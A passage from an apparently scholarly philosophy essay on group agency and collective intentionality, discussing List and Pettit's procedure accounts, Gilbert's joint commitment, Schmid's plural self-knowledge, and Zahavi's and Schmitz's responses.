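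Strict priority rules face a related regress. Townsend credits Cathal O'Madagain with the point that a group must also decide the order of questions, and might need another procedure to do so. But a group need not choose its own procedure. A statute can create a court and tell it how to vote, a founder can write a charity's constitution, and a family can form habits without deciding on them. List's definition concerns how a group is organised and leaves open who organised it. This avoids the regress for many groups, although it does not settle whether people who organise themselves must first think of themselves as "we".

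Townsend suggests that other people's recognition helps to make a group an agent. Some philosophers think that a child becomes responsible partly because adults treat her as responsible, and a firm may likewise become more consistent because its customers and creditors hold it to its promises. This would add a social condition to Pettit's account, but the firm would still need some way to keep track of what it had promised.

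### Whether a captured procedure still speaks for the group

Another objection is that people can take over a group's procedure and use it for ends the group does not have. Suppose a charity for the homeless elects its board at an annual meeting that few members attend. A property developer pays thirty friends to join, and they elect a board that votes to sell him the charity's hostel cheaply. Every step follows the rules. If the charity's attitudes are whatever its procedure produces, then the charity now wants to enrich the developer, which seems false.

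Capture can distort beliefs as well. Moen describes a three-member group that uses a premise-based procedure. All the members believe one of the premises, and the evidence for it is clear. But two of them want to block the conclusion, so they vote against the premise, and the group rejects something that every member believes. List and Pettit treat members as a group's "eyes and ears", but Moen objects that members, unlike real eyes and ears, can have an interest in misleading the group.

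The best reply is that a group's attitudes are the states that guide its conduct, and a resolution in the minutes does not yet do that. If the staff refuse to complete the sale and the next meeting removes the board, the vote was a failed attempt to give the charity a new goal. If the board stays for ten years and the staff carry out its wishes, it is more accurate to say that the charity's goals have changed for the worse. French can go further and deny that the first vote was a corporate decision, because it violated the charity's established policy.

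This reply concedes that following a procedure is not enough for a group to have an attitude, because the charity's other attitudes and what its members go on to do matter too. But the objection does not show that a group could have attitudes without a procedure, and the charity would have been at least as easy to misuse without one.

### Which need the argument establishes

List and Pettit's argument best supports the coherence reading of "need". A group that faces many connected questions over time, and whose members may disagree, can keep its attitudes consistent only if it has some organised way of answering them. This holds for courts, firms and parties, although the method can be informal and the group can tolerate occasional lapses. Flanagan's argument adds some support for the evidential reading, because observers often need to know the procedure before they can tell what a divided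 group has decided.

The constitutive reading would require two further claims, that a group has no attitudes at all unless it would remain coherent through changes in its members' opinions and circumstances, and that only a procedure could keep it coherent. Pettit's treatment of the beach rescue gives the first claim some plausibility for lasting agents, since people who could not cope with a slightly different emergency hardly count as an agent. The claim is less plausible for a single intention. The friends can intend to walk to the river this afternoon even if they would disagree about what to do tomorrow, and while they agree, their agreement keeps their plan consistent. The argument therefore gives good reason to deny that they are a lasting group agent, but not to deny that they have an intention as a pair.

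## Gilbert's account of joint commitment

On Margaret Gilbert's account, the two friends who set off for the river do have an intention as a pair. They made a joint commitment when one proposed the walk and the other picked up her coat, and they didn't first need a voting rule or a settled way of deciding. Gilbert's main evidence is what people who act together think they may demand of one another.

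### What people who walk together owe each other

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, imagines that Marta and José are walking to the bank together when José stops. Marta can ask him to explain himself, tell him to keep going, or say crossly that they are nowhere near the bank. It is not obvious that a passer-by could do any of this. Gilbert says that Marta has the standing, a kind of authority, to make such demands. For Gilbert, this is the same as saying that José owes it to Marta to keep walking and that Marta has a right against him that he do so.

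Having standing is different from being justified. It might be kinder for Marta to ask whether something is wrong, and if the two were on their way to rob the bank, she should not urge him on.

José also can't just announce that he is going home. To drop out without fault, he needs Marta's agreement, which Gilbert calls her concurrence. What requires concurrence depends on what the two people think they are doing together. In another of Gilbert's examples, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk on together as they talk, understanding that this will last only as long as it suits them both. Patty can stop whenever she likes, but she might need Fred's concurrence to stay with him all the way to Central Park once she learns that he is going there.

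Gilbert also observes that "We are storming the Bastille" can explain why someone is running forward even if she has no personal wish to take it. Two people can also have a goal together that neither has personally. Marta may secretly plan to start a quarrel halfway to the bank so that they give up, while José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert thinks that getting to the bank can still be their collective goal.

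This last claim is the easiest to doubt. If a group's attitudes are the states that guide its conduct, as List thinks, it is unclear how the pair can intend to reach the bank while both are working against getting there. Gilbert could answer that the goal still guides part of what they do, because each keeps walking until they have an excuse the other might accept. Their private plans alone would not explain why they bother with excuses.

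### How a joint commitment arises

Gilbert starts from a decision that one person makes alone. In an example from *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert 2015), Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and then criticises herself. She has made a mistake even if she chose the café on a whim, because her decision gives her sufficient reason to go there, other things being equal, until she changes her mind. Her decision is a commitment that she made alone and can cancel alone.

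Two or more people can also impose a commitment on themselves together. Suppose Bob asks Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she answers, "Yes! Let's". In the basic case, a joint commitment arises as follows:

1. Bob is ready for the two of them to be committed to dancing together, and he expresses this openly.
2. Lily is ready for the same commitment and expresses this openly too.
3. Both expressions are common knowledge between them, which for Gilbert means roughly that they are entirely out in the open.
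4. The commitment then exists without any further step, and it binds the two of them as one.

Bob and Lily find the third step easier than List's two generals would, because each can see that the other has heard.

Gilbert clarifies in *Life in Groups* (2023) that readiness is unconditional. Each person expresses it outright, knowing that the commitment will begin only when both have done so. If Bob and Lily each said only "I'm ready if you are", they would have two conditional offers, and one of them would have to make another move. The readiness must also be real, so outward signs are not enough, and whether AI agents can commit jointly remains open. The signs need not be words. In one of Gilbert's examples, Maria is struggling to get a heavy suitcase into her car, and Isaac hurries over to help. The two may become jointly committed to loading it before either speaks.

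In Gilbert's phrase, people jointly commit to intend, believe or pursue something "as a body". This means that together they are to act and speak as a single person with that attitude would. If two people are giving a room a single coat of paint, for example, one should not repaint the wall that the other has just finished. With beliefs, what people say often matters most. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not look amazed when he tells her that he is about to prove an important theorem.

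This account explains why José needs Marta's concurrence. They made the commitment together, so neither can cancel it alone unless they have an understanding that allows it. It also explains why Marta has the standing to tell José to walk on. She helped determine what he ought to do, so she is demanding something that is in a sense hers. The "ought" here is not specifically moral. José's reluctance does not release him, but moral reasons can outweigh the commitment. If he heard that his child was ill, he would be right to hurry home, although the commitment would stand until he and Marta cancelled it.

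According to *Shared intention and personal intentions*, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend as a body to do something. A group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believe it as a body. Neither definition includes a procedure for combining members' attitudes.

### Views that no member holds

In one of Gilbert's examples, a woman says of her book group, "We thought that novel was far too long." Gilbert and Pilchman, in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* (2014), argue that everyday statements like this don't mean that all or most of the members thought so, though that is a natural reading. They support this with a simpler case, in which Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant and Karen agrees in order to be agreeable. When Fred comes along grumbling about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems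 to be right, whatever she and Joe privately think.

The book group could reach its verdict in the same way. Suppose the first speaker has not finished the novel and calls it far too long because she has to say something. Another member agrees because he wants to end the discussion, a third defers to the first speaker, and a fourth hopes to win her favour. Gilbert and Pilchman mention all three motives for agreeing. Nobody personally thinks the novel is too long, but they have all openly shown that they are ready to let this stand as the group's view. On Gilbert's account, the group now believes that the novel is too long. Andersen (2017) notes that the members' willingness can be tacit, and that Gilbert thinks such beliefs form all the time in everyday life and in education.

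A member who praises the novel's length at the next meeting can expect someone to object, "But we thought it was too long!" She can avoid this by saying "Personally, I liked it". People who merely happen to share an opinion do not owe it to one another to mark their disagreement as personal. The group's view may also change what members think. Gilbert and Pilchman expect someone who had no opinion to adopt the group's, and Andersen quotes Gilbert's suggestion that collective beliefs can inhibit members from pursuing their doubts.

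Roth's three travellers also acted on a conclusion that none of them accepted, but they reached it by applying a rule to their opinions. The book group did not count opinions, so a group's view can differ from its members' views without a voting rule. A defender of procedure accounts could reply that proposing a view and waiting for objections is an informal procedure. That reply is plausible for a book group that meets every month, but less so for Joe and Karen, who may have exchanged only one remark.

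### Basic and derived cases

In the basic case, people commit directly to a particular intention or belief. In a derived case, which Gilbert calls "non-basic" or "authority-involving", they first commit to letting a person or rule settle what they will intend or believe. In Gilbert's example, Jane tells her husband Tom, "You decide where we go", and he answers, "Okay!" If Tom then chooses Lisbon, they are jointly committed to going there even though Jane has never mentioned it.

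A group can give a leader the same authority over its beliefs. In an example from Gilbert and Pilchman, the members are jointly committed to believing whatever their leader says in a certain context, and the leader says, "Eating meat is wrong." The group now believes this, though members who did not hear the leader may not know what they are committed to. The members can also limit what the leader may decide and how. Such limits help Gilbert's account handle the case of the charity whose board sold its hostel cheaply to a developer. If the members authorised the board only to house homeless people, its vote to enrich the developer arguably created no joint commitment and so gave the charity no new goal.

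A rule can take the leader's place. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 162*, a newspaper column on *Life in Groups*, describes a committee of six choosing a candidate for a post. Three members abstain, one votes against Mario Rossi, and two vote for him. The procedure counts only the votes cast, so the committee's official position is that Rossi is the best candidate, although only a third of its members voted for him.

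The rule and the votes explain why the answer is Rossi, but not why the member who voted against him may not announce that the committee preferred someone else. A journalist could apply the same rule to the opinions of six strangers and get the same answer, but none of the strangers would have to respect it. On Gilbert's account, the committee members have to respect it because they jointly committed to accepting whatever the rule produced. A voting rule can thus give a group attitudes, but its authority over the members comes from a joint commitment. It remains a separate dispute whether this also makes the commitment prior to the procedure in explaining what a group is.

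A joint commitment does not by itself keep a group consistent. The members of List and Pettit's political party could jointly commit to lower taxes, higher defence spending, no borrowing and no cuts elsewhere. They would then have to act like a single person whose plans cannot all succeed. Each member could demand that the party resolve the conflict, but Gilbert's account does not determine which plan it should drop. So even if Gilbert is right about what collective attitudes are, List and Pettit can still be right that a lasting group needs some organised way to keep those attitudes coherent.

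### Employees, coerced parties and silent walkers

A large firm is a difficult case for Gilbert because it can include people who never expressed readiness to be jointly committed. For example, a warehouse worker sent by an agency might do what her supervisor asks without knowing that the firm intends to open a branch in Brazil. The firm's size is not itself the problem, since the parties to a joint commitment do not have to know one another. Gilbert allows people to express readiness towards, say, whoever lives on the same island, as long as it is common knowledge in that population that its members have done so.

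By following instructions, she may have openly shown that she is ready to let the managers decide, but her behaviour fits just as well with a personal decision to exchange work for pay. If she has shown that readiness, her ignorance of the plan would not matter, because people in derived cases can be ignorant of what they are committed to.

Gilbert could instead deny that the worker is a party. Her book on political obligation makes a similar move about states, allowing that someone can live in a political society without being a member of it. A review of *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2007) compares such a resident to a swallowed coin, which is inside a person but not part of her. If the worker is not a party, the intention to open a branch would belong to the directors and whoever else had joined in the commitment. This answer is coherent, but it means that "the firm intends" is about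 far fewer people than one might think. List and Pettit can handle the case more easily, because on their account the worker can contribute to the firm's attitudes without committing to anything.

*Comment on Margaret Gilbert* raises a related objection, that most people cannot leave their families, ethnic groups or states as freely as an agreement-based view of groups assumes. Gilbert does not think that joint commitments require an agreement, or that people always make them freely. But people can be born into a group without committing to anything, and her account would not explain how they could hold attitudes together before they commit.

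Gilbert accepts that people can make a joint commitment under threat. Someone can be ready to commit, in her sense, as long as she would rather do so than suffer the penalty. Gilbert observes that a robber who says "Give me your money!" has no standing to demand it. But if he forces Marta at gunpoint to agree to walk to the bank with him, and she is ready in Gilbert's sense, they are jointly committed. The awkward consequence is that he has the standing to rebuke her if she stops.

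Gilbert can reply that the robber should not make this demand and that Marta may be entirely right to run away, because having the standing to make a demand does not justify making it, and her obligation is not a moral one. It still seems odd that she owes him her company. The result is easier to accept for collective beliefs. If ministers assent to a dictator's view out of fear, it is plausible that this is now the cabinet's view.

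Two people who silently fall into step are a borderline case. Gilbert does not require them to speak, and she thinks two people can become jointly committed to acknowledging that they are both there when one catches the other's eye. But this is not yet a commitment to walk together. They may have made that commitment if one waits while the other ties a shoelace, and they nod and go on. A good test is whether either could properly complain if the other turned off without a word.

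Often neither walker would know whether such a complaint was appropriate. In those cases it is not common knowledge that both have expressed readiness, so on Gilbert's account they have no joint commitment. This seems right for two strangers leaving a station, but less clearly right for an old couple who have walked together every evening for years without ever discussing it. Gilbert can say that the couple's commitment formed gradually, since she allows that making one can take time.

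### Whether groups believe or only accept

Some philosophers grant that Gilbert has described something real but deny that it is belief. They use L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief, a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent, and argue on that basis, without believing it. Cohen thought that organisations have no feelings and so accept things but do not believe them.

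The later critics, whom Gilbert calls rejectionists, mostly drop the appeal to feelings. They say belief is involuntary, aims at truth and follows the evidence, while acceptance is voluntary, aims at what is useful and can change with the context. On this view, the book group's verdict looks like acceptance, because the members agreed to it for reasons that had little to do with the novel.

Gilbert and Pilchman reply first that collective beliefs are not acceptances either. Nobody can accept something on another's behalf without authorisation, so if a group accepts something, the group itself must have willed this. But suppose one of six strangers in a train compartment says, "Phew! It's far too stuffy in here", and the others murmur their agreement. They now have a collective belief, but they were not a group until they formed it, so no group could have willed it. Even an existing group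 need not will its beliefs. When members of a philosophy department agree, after many hours, that their meeting has gone on long enough, the department has not first resolved to believe this.

Gilbert and Raul Hakli disagree about whether a group can believe something simply because it wants to. Gilbert imagines that Fran and her partner Trudy agree they need to believe their future is bright. They do not yet believe it together. To do so, one of them has to say something like "Our future is indeed bright!" and the other has to concur. Hakli objects that this takes hardly any effort, so the belief still comes from the couple's will. Gilbert and Pilchman answer that an interruption or second thoughts could stop the couple from forming the belief. They concede that if Hakli is right, some collective beliefs may be neither belief nor acceptance as the critics define them.

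This leads to their second reply, that both definitions come from the study of individuals and may not fit groups. They recommend examining group belief and individual belief each largely on its own terms, as Plato did with justice in the city and in the person in the *Republic*. One can then ask what the two kinds of belief have in common, such as aiming at truth.

The argument from the train is weaker than the second reply, because a critic can say that the strangers became a group by accepting that the compartment was stuffy, just as two people become a couple by marrying. But if the second reply is right that collective belief can relate to evidence differently from individual belief, one cannot assume that a group with a collective belief will behave as a person with that belief would. So it matters whether the book group goes on to choose shorter novels or forgets its verdict once everyone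 has gone home.

Neither outcome would show that group attitudes require a procedure, because accepting something together is also a collective attitude. The dispute also does not affect the friends' intention, since intentions, unlike beliefs, are supposed to be voluntary.

### Whether the account is circular

Gilbert's claim that people become jointly committed by expressing readiness to be jointly committed is not circular, because it explains how people create a joint commitment, not what one is. She explains separately that a joint commitment is a constraint that binds people as one and that none of them can normally cancel alone. Similarly, it is not circular to say that couples marry by declaring that they are willing to be married. Her account of believing something "as a body" is not circular either, because she explains it by comparison with a single believer.

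The example of marriage suggests a deeper problem, however, because couples can marry only where a practice of marriage already exists. Stahl (2014), in *The conditions of collectivity*, uses Gilbert's own arguments to conclude that sharing attitudes depends on complex social practices and is therefore not a basic social phenomenon. If people need shared norms before a murmur can count as an expression of readiness, joint commitments cannot be the origin of all shared norms. Gilbert can reply that Isaac and Maria need no established signal to lift a suitcase together. Even if Stahl is right, the conclusion is a bigger problem for her wider ambition to explain social rules and conventions than for her account of the two friends, who already share many practices.

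### A subject for every walk

List objects that if every joint action creates a plural subject, the world contains far more subjects than we need. Gilbert replies that "plural subject" is her label for people who are jointly committed (Schmid uses the term differently). She does not think that two people create a new centre of consciousness whenever they go for a walk together.

Gilbert also points out that Ockham's razor, the rule against multiplying entities beyond necessity, permits the ones we need. In her view, we need joint commitments to explain why people who act together can make demands of one another. Two friends may each intend to walk to the river, and each may know the other's intention, without owing each other anything. Gilbert adds that agreements and collective beliefs also involve joint commitments, so we need the notion for more than explaining how people act together.

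This argument depends on whether something more familiar, most obviously morality, could explain the demands. If one friend has led the other to rely on her company, she may have a moral duty not to walk off. Gilbert doubts that such a duty would give the other friend the authority to demand that she stay. She also notes that the right to demand that the other party keep an agreement is part of what an agreement is, while reliance usually accompanies agreements but is not part of what they are. Someone who thinks the robber has no right to Marta's company will be less sure that every agreement carries such a right.

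List's objection is mainly about coordination. Gilbert can agree that common attitudes are enough to get the friends to the river together, because her argument depends on what they owe each other on the way. Her first reply makes plural subjects less extravagant than List suggests, because two people with a joint commitment are hardly more mysterious than two people who have made a promise. But it also makes plural subjects less like group agents. If the friends' intention consists in a commitment to act as one person with that intention would, the pair can have it without the lasting capacity to form beliefs and goals that List expects of an agent.

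## Schmid's account of self-authorised group attitudes

Hans Bernhard Schmid agrees with Gilbert about the two friends, but he starts from how they know what they are doing rather than from what they owe each other. He thinks that an intention is mine because I know it in a special way, and that an intention can be ours because we know it together in a similar way.

### What makes an intention mine

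In *The subject of "We intend"*, Schmid (2017) uses "self-knowledge" for the way people normally know their own intentions. He thinks it differs in kind from knowledge of anything else because it does four things.

The first is self-identification. Someone who knows "I intend to leave" cannot wonder who intends to leave. Other knowledge about oneself can leave this question open. Schmid (2017), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, retells a story about Ernst Mach, who boarded a bus, saw a shabby schoolmaster getting on from the other side, and didn't realise that he was looking into a mirror. Mach knew that the man was shabby but not that he himself was. He could not have been wrong in the same way about who intended to board the bus. Self-identification guarantees very little else, since a person can still be mistaken about what she intends, or take a wish for an intention.

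The second is self-validation, which means that people know their intentions without evidence. A woman walking to the shop knows where she is going without having to observe her movements. Schmid allows that people sometimes learn what they truly intend by reading their diaries, but he thinks this is unusual.

Self-commitment, the third, means that nobody can knowingly intend something and be indifferent to it. I can know that my neighbour intends to run a marathon and not care, but I contradict myself if I say "I intend to run a marathon, but I don't care at all". Schmid compares this to the oddity of saying "It isn't raining, but I believe that it is".

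The fourth is self-authorisation, the authority that comes from making up one's own mind. If a man says he is going to resign, we normally take his word over a colleague's guess, though the colleague may know him well and may occasionally be right. The man's word counts for more because the decision is his, not because he has a better view of himself. Schmid therefore finds the label "self-knowledge" misleading, and says he also has self-determination in mind.

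### Whether "we intend" works in the same way

Schmid first raises an objection to his own account. I can have self-knowledge only of myself, and "we" includes other people, so "we intend" seems to combine each person's self-knowledge with ordinary knowledge of the others.

In self-identification, "we" seems to pick out particular people, and I can pick them out wrongly. Schmid's example is a person ready to cooperate with what turns out to be a display dummy. We might imagine a man in a dim shop who takes hold of one end of a table and waits for the figure at the other end to lift. He thinks "we intend to move this table", but the figure is a dummy, so there is no "we".

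Schmid answers that people who act together spontaneously don't first establish who belongs to the group. They already have a "sense of us", as a person acting alone has a sense of herself. He admits that this sense can go wrong, and offers two ways of dealing with the dummy case. One is to say that the man's thought only resembles a real "we intend", which has a different form because it exists between people and not in each head separately. This is consistent, but it gives up much of what made self-identification special, because the man cannot tell from the inside which thought he is having, while a shop assistant who knows about the dummy can.

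The other is to argue that "I intend" can be mistaken too. Two academics at a conference decide to write a paper together. One of them later forgets that the plan was joint and comes to think of the paper as his own. Some weeks later, his colleague rings to ask how his part is going. Schmid says it would not be enough for him to apologise for having started on her chapters as well as his, because his deeper mistake was to think "I intend to write this paper" when the intention was theirs.

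This shows that people can be wrong about whose project something is, but not that "I" can fail in the way "we" fails with the dummy. The forgetful author does now intend to write the paper alone, and he is right about who has that intention. He has overlooked another intention, which he shares.

The case also raises a difficulty for Schmid. If an intention is ours because we know it as ours, it is unclear why the paper is still a joint project while one author has forgotten that it is. Gilbert can say that the joint commitment binds him until both of them cancel it, even if he has forgotten it. Schmid's best answer is that an intention is mine because I have the capacity to know it. A man who opens the fridge and can't think what he wanted has not lost his intention if it comes back to him a moment later. The author is in a similar position if he recognises the plan as soon as his colleague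 rings, but not if he has forgotten it for good.

Self-validation looks no easier to extend to groups, because to know what we intend, I seem to need to remember what we agreed and watch what you are doing. Schmid replies by comparing your actions with my own future actions. When I bake a cake, I know that I am about to beat the eggs without predicting it from evidence. When we bake together, I have a sense of what you are about to do in the same way. If you then reach for the wrong bowl, I correct you rather than conclude that we must intend to make something else.

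This fits the friends well once they have set off. If one of them turns towards the castle, the other will say "Aren't we going to the river?" It fits less well when they are still forming the intention. When Gina asked Harry whether they should go to the library, she needed to hear him say "Sure", and if he had been saying it to someone on his phone, she would have been wrong about what they intended. Schmid can say that hearing Harry helps to form the intention and is not her evidence for it afterwards. But unlike her knowledge of her own plans, her knowledge of what they intend still depends on having understood him correctly.

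The objection to self-commitment is that a group member can often sensibly ask, "We intend to do it, but why should I bother?" If forty neighbours intend to clean a beach on Saturday, the work will still get done if one of them stays in bed. Someone can also say without contradiction that her choir intends to go on a tour and that the tour is a terrible idea. Schmid accepts this and says the situation is familiar to anyone in a democratic group. But he argues that the singer's disagreement creates a tension that she and the others ought to resolve through discussion, even if in practice groups have to live with dissenters.

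His answer works better for the dissenting singer than for the neighbour in bed, who has no objection to the plan. It also makes the plural commitment much weaker than the singular one, since "we intend" commits the singer to a discussion, while "I intend" would commit her to the tour. The difference is small for two people on a walk, because neither can leave the walking to the other.

### Members as co-authors

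Self-authorisation is the hardest function to extend to groups. When one person makes up her mind, she does so from a single standpoint, and what she decides settles what she intends. Schmid concedes that a group has no such standpoint. When two friends decide to go for a walk, for example, they are still two people deciding. Jean-Jacques Rousseau sometimes wrote as if the citizens of a state formed one common self, and Schmid regards this as a serious misunderstanding.

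Schmid thinks the friends nevertheless have authority over what they intend, because they are co-authors of that intention. On his account, an attitude belongs to a group when the members accept it together. Each member can then say what "we" intend as someone who helped decide it, although none can decide it alone.

Schmid calls this authority "democratic", in contrast to the "autocratic" authority that a person has over her own mind. Like Gilbert, he thinks that a captain or a majority rule can decide for a group only because its members jointly accept the arrangement. Their acceptance makes them co-authors even where a captain never asks their opinion, so authority can be democratic in his sense without a vote.

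As evidence, Schmid points out that when we want to know what a group intends, our first instinct is to ask a member. Members are usually better informed, but he thinks we also defer to them because they took part in forming the attitude.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because the people who form a plan normally also know most about it. But suppose a waiter has overheard the friends' whole conversation. He can report as accurately as they can that they talked about walking to the river. If they left it slightly open whether to go today or tomorrow, he can only report that they left it open. If someone asks the friends, however, one can say "Today, I think?", the other can nod, and the question is then settled. The waiter could not have settled it, however closely he had listened. This supports Schmid's claim that members' authority is more than good information.

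The example also shows how limited the authority is. If one friend says "We're going today" and the other says "No, we aren't", the first has settled nothing. A sceptic could add that each friend has authority only over her own intention. When the second one nods, she makes up her own mind, and the plan is complete because both have now done so. On this reading, the example contains two ordinary cases of self-authorisation and no plural one. Schmid would have to reply that the friends answer a single question, "What shall we do?", and that neither can answer it by deciding only what she will do herself. That is plausible, but it depends on his view that a joint intention is more than two matching intentions, and the waiter example does not help to establish that view.

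*Transparent Self-Knowledge for Groups* offers a less demanding explanation of why groups can speak for themselves. It bases authority on reliability, so a speaker deserves deference about an attitude when her beliefs about it are more likely to be knowledge than other people's. Groups are usually well placed to know their own attitudes, though they can be wrong. This would explain why we usually ask members, but it would also give a well-placed waiter as much authority as the friends.

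Schmid's most difficult example is his own workplace, the Philosophy Department of the University of Vienna. The department may have decided something without telling him, and a visitor may know about the decision when he does not. If members had authority simply by being members, Schmid's word about what "we, the department" intend should count for more than the visitor's, but it plainly doesn't.

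He is arguably an indirect co-author, because he accepts the arrangement under which his colleagues can decide in his absence. Unlike the visitor, he therefore has standing to complain that nobody consulted him or to ask the department to reconsider. But he doesn't thereby know what was decided, and would have to look in the minutes like anyone else. In a single person, self-validation and self-authorisation go together, since someone who makes up her mind normally knows what she has decided. In the department, Schmid can have self-authorisation without self-validation, because he has authority over an attitude he knows nothing about. His account is therefore most convincing for small groups whose members settle things face to face. For larger ones, Flanagan is still right that one often has to know how a group decides before one can tell what it has decided.

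### The argument against singular-only subjects

The comparison between "I" and "we" shows at most that plural subjects are possible. To show that they exist, Schmid argues by elimination against singularism, the view that all subjects are singular. His argument has five premises:

1. Some joint actions are one action with several participants, such as a single tango that two people dance.
2. Such an action is intentional only if the participants intend it collectively.
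3. An intention can be collective only in its content (what people intend), its mode (the manner in which they intend it) or its subject (who intends it).
4. It cannot be collective in content alone. People can intend only their own actions, and since neither dancer can perform the tango by herself, neither can intend it by herself.
5. Accounts that place the collectivity in the mode really place it in the subject.

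If all five are true, some intentions have a plural subject. A singularist who accepts the other premises has to give up the first and say that nobody ever dances a tango with anyone. There would only be two people, each dancing a part and holding beliefs about the other. Conversations would likewise consist of separate people saying things in turn. Schmid thinks this is absurd enough to refute singularism.

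Bratman would reject the fourth premise. On his analysis, each dancer has an intention of the form "I intend that we dance", so the "we" appears only in what she intends. People seem to intend things they cannot do alone. A mother can intend that she and her son catch the 8.15 train if she expects him to come along. Schmid would say she really intends to bring it about that they catch it. That description fits a parent with a small child, but it is odd for two dancers, neither of whom is managing the other. Bratman can answer that each dancer relies on the other to have a matching intention, so neither has to bring it about that they dance. The premise is therefore less secure than Schmid's argument requires.

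Searle would reject the fifth premise, because he takes the special "we" form to belong to individuals' intentions, with no collective subject. The man in the shop could then have a complete we-intention even with nobody at the other end of the table. Schmid replies that a "we" mode already includes a collective subject, because it changes who is doing the intending. Raimo Tuomela, the philosopher most closely associated with mode accounts, describes Schmid's view in *Response to Schmid's paper* as an "interesting and fine" account of the we-mode in terms of its subject. Tuomela thus recognises it as an account of the same phenomenon, but this does not commit him to Schmid's claim that every mode account must take that form.

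The second premise assumes more than it seems to. A singularist can say that there is one tango, which consists of two people's movements, and that it is intentional because each dancer intends her part as a part of the whole. She can therefore still accept that people dance together. If Schmid objects that this leaves out the sense in which the dance is theirs, he assumes what his argument was supposed to prove.

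### A subject as a way of intending

Many philosophers resist plural subjects because they find them spooky. When two friends go for a walk, there are two people on the path and no third subject called "the we". Searle called the idea of a group's mind a "perfectly dreadful metaphysical excrescence".

Schmid agrees that there is no third subject on the path, but he adds that a person walking alone has no extra thing called "the I" walking with her or steering her from inside either. David Hume looked for a self among his experiences and could not find one. Schmid concludes that "subject" describes how someone intends something, much as "slowly" describes how someone walks, and does not name an object that has intentions. To intend self-knowingly is to intend as a subject, and people can do this alone or together.

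Schmid offers a test of whether one has accepted this. Someone may object that he has described self-knowledge at length without saying who has it. Schmid thinks the objector repeats the mistake by looking for an object behind the knowing.

This is a good answer to List's complaint that plural subjects add unnecessary entities to the world. If "plural subject" describes how the friends intend their walk, the world contains only the two friends and the walk. The comparison with "I" is imperfect, though. Even if there is no inner self, we can point to a living human being who intends to walk. For "we" there are only the two human beings, and a critic may still ask why what they do has one subject instead of two.

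The answer also makes Schmid's plural subjects very different from List and Pettit's group agents. A way of intending lasts only as long as people intend in that way. Zahavi (2018), in *Collective intentionality and plural pre-reflective self-awareness*, quotes Schmid's remark that two people may team up spontaneously and part a minute later, after which their plural self is gone. A housing cooperative has to keep its plans for years as its members change, and self-knowledge alone does not explain how it does so.

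### Zahavi's criticism

Elsewhere Schmid describes what the friends share as "plural pre-reflective self-awareness". Pre-reflective self-awareness is the awareness people have of an experience simply by having it, before they turn their attention to it. Someone absorbed in a novel, for example, is aware of reading even though she is not thinking about herself. Schmid claims that the plural kind does for a common mind what the singular kind does for an individual one. The phenomenologist Dan Zahavi, who has written at length about the singular kind, concludes that "the differences dwarf the similarities" between the two.

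Zahavi's main objection is that singular and plural self-awareness are not equally basic. He thinks that every conscious creature, including a newborn baby, has singular self-awareness, and that people could not be aware of themselves as "us" without it. Schmid has suggested that children may instead first become aware of themselves as members of a group. Zahavi cites evidence against this. Newborns can already tell their own touch from someone else's, and children recognise themselves in a mirror at 18 to 24 months, but they begin to favour their own group and conform to it only at around three or four. Conforming to a group may not be a good measure of a "sense of us", which a baby playing with her father might have much earlier, but the findings still count against the claim that plural self-awareness comes first.

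Zahavi (2017), in *Pre-Reflective Self-Awareness and Experiential Selfhood*, adds the case of a young adult with autism who reported that he had not realised there were other people until he was about seven. Zahavi thinks it would be absurd to conclude that the man had no experiences of his own before then. One person's recollection is weak evidence about how children develop, but Zahavi needs to show only that singular self-awareness is possible without the plural kind.

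A second objection concerns what unifies a mind. In Schmid's account, members feel pressure to make their attitudes consistent, and this helps to unite them. Zahavi replies that individual experience isn't unified in this way. If I hear rain while I smell coffee, both experiences are already mine, and I don't have to reconcile them. This is a fair point about experiences, but it has less force against an account of intentions. A person who intends to be in two places at noon has to reconcile her plans, and so do two people who intend to be in both places together at that time.

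Schmid's account has more difficulty with shared feelings. He has argued that when two parents stand beside the body of their child, both literally take part in one grief. He also says that people can share a feeling and yet feel it differently. For example, after a successful concert, the composer is exuberant and the oboist content, but they share one joy. Zahavi compares this to the blind men who touch different parts of one elephant. An elephant is an object that several people can experience differently, but a feeling is itself an experience, so Schmid seems to need a second experience through which each person experiences the feeling. Philosophers introduced pre-reflective self-awareness to avoid treating experiences as objects that we observe.

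At the seminar where Zahavi discussed autism, Janko Nešić raised a related objection that if a group has only one feeling of sorrow, only one subject can be having it, so the parents are not two subjects. Neither objection applies easily to intentions, because two people can have one plan in which each has a different part. For example, one may carry the map and the other the sandwiches.

Zahavi's last complaint is that Schmid does not explain how a "we" begins. One would expect two strangers to become a "we" by looking at each other, talking or noticing the same thing. Schmid replies that communication is already something people do together, so it presupposes the "sense of us" that it is supposed to explain. Zahavi thinks people must first experience each other as subjects, above all face to face. He seems right that something has to happen between Gina and Harry before they intend anything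 together, even if their conversation is itself a joint activity.

In *We, Together*, Schmid (2023) still holds that people are the plural subjects of their shared intentions "in the same way" as each is the singular subject of her own, and one chapter is called *Plural Self-Validation*. He had already responded to the charge that the two cases differ in his 2017 paper. There he grants a difference for each of the four functions and says that only someone who assumes that all subjects are singular should find this surprising. This does not answer the objection that plural self-awareness depends on singular self-awareness. But Schmid could concede the dependence and keep most of his account, because a plural subject can be real even if only people who are already aware of themselves can form one.

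### Schmitz's alternative

In *Co-Subjective Consciousness Constitutes Collectives* (2018), Michael Schmitz tries to explain how that happens. He agrees with Schmid that there are collective subjects and that self-awareness makes them what they are, but he denies that the self-awareness is the subject. For him, an individual subject is a creature of flesh and blood, and a collective subject consists of such creatures who are aware of one another in a certain way.

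They have to represent each other as co-subjects, meaning people with whom they take up a position towards the world. When two people watch a bird together, each attends to the bird, not to the other, but is aware of the other as someone she is watching it with. Intending works similarly. If one person says "Let's go for a walk together, shall we?" and the other answers "Yes, let's go!", the first proposes a goal, the second completes its adoption, and both are aware of adopting it together. Neither is reporting an intention that already exists.

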